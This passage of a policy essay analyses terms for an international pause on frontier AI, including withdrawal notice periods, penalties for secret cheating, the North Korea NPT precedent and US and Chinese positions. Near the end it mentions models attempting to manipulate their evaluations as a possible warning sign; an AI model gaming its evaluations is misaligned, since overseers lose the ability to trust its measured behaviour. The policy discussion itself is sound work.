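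*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends much easier terms. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

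Suppose a government comes to believe that an open race is worth 12 a month to it, more than the 10 it gets from the pause. It could also cheat and earn 16 a month for six months before the others caught it and the race began. With the same discount factor, the others would need to impose at least this penalty on a caught cheat to make secret cheating the worse choice:

| Rule for leaving | Penalty needed |
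|---|---|
| Leave at once | 29 |
| Four months' notice | 39 |
| Twelve months' notice | 54 |
| Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | 83 |

In the last row, leaving would hurt the government more than complying, so the penalty only has to make cheating worse than complying. Rules that make it hard to leave keep members in, but they also make a member that wants to race more likely to do it secretly. If leaving is easy, that member can leave openly, and the others can see what it is doing.

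Easy exit also has drawbacks. North Korea acquired nuclear technology as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state could similarly use an AI pause to build data centres and train staff, then give notice just before it was ready to race. The notice period should give the other members at least enough time to respond, and inspections should continue throughout it. Four months may be too short unless the members have already prepared a joint response.

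The five-year term creates a separate problem because members who expect an agreement to end have less reason to keep it beforehand, as with the vitamin C cartel. Finke acknowledges that developers might spend the last part of the term preparing to resume. Making renewal automatic unless members vote to stop would help, because nobody could be sure which year was the last.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

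By early December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly committed to a verified slowdown. President Trump had rejected international governance of AI, and Beijing had dismissed Amodei's plan. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation to share the technology and coordinate rules, but the proposal did not include a pause. The two countries agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that they can settle a narrow point even while competing.

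Goldstein (2026) thinks China is unlikely to join a pause. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, he argues that Beijing is determined to close the gap in computing power and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to blunt the American advantage. That may be right, but a government can support limits for selfish reasons and still comply with them.

Wagman (2026) is more hopeful in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Neither country gains from losing control of its own AI, so they could agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown without first negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. The signs might include a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. This would require less of both governments at the start. But most of these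 signs would appear inside the leading laboratories, and a country that reported them honestly would reveal to its rival how close it was to a breakthrough. The proposal therefore mostly postpones the dispute over inspections.

Politics could also change faster than these positions suggest. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). If an agreement became possible, the history of warship limits suggests first limiting what each side can largely see for itself, such as the number of very large data centres. Such a limit would miss small projects and would not show what the chips were computing, but neither government would have to let the other's inspectors near its models.
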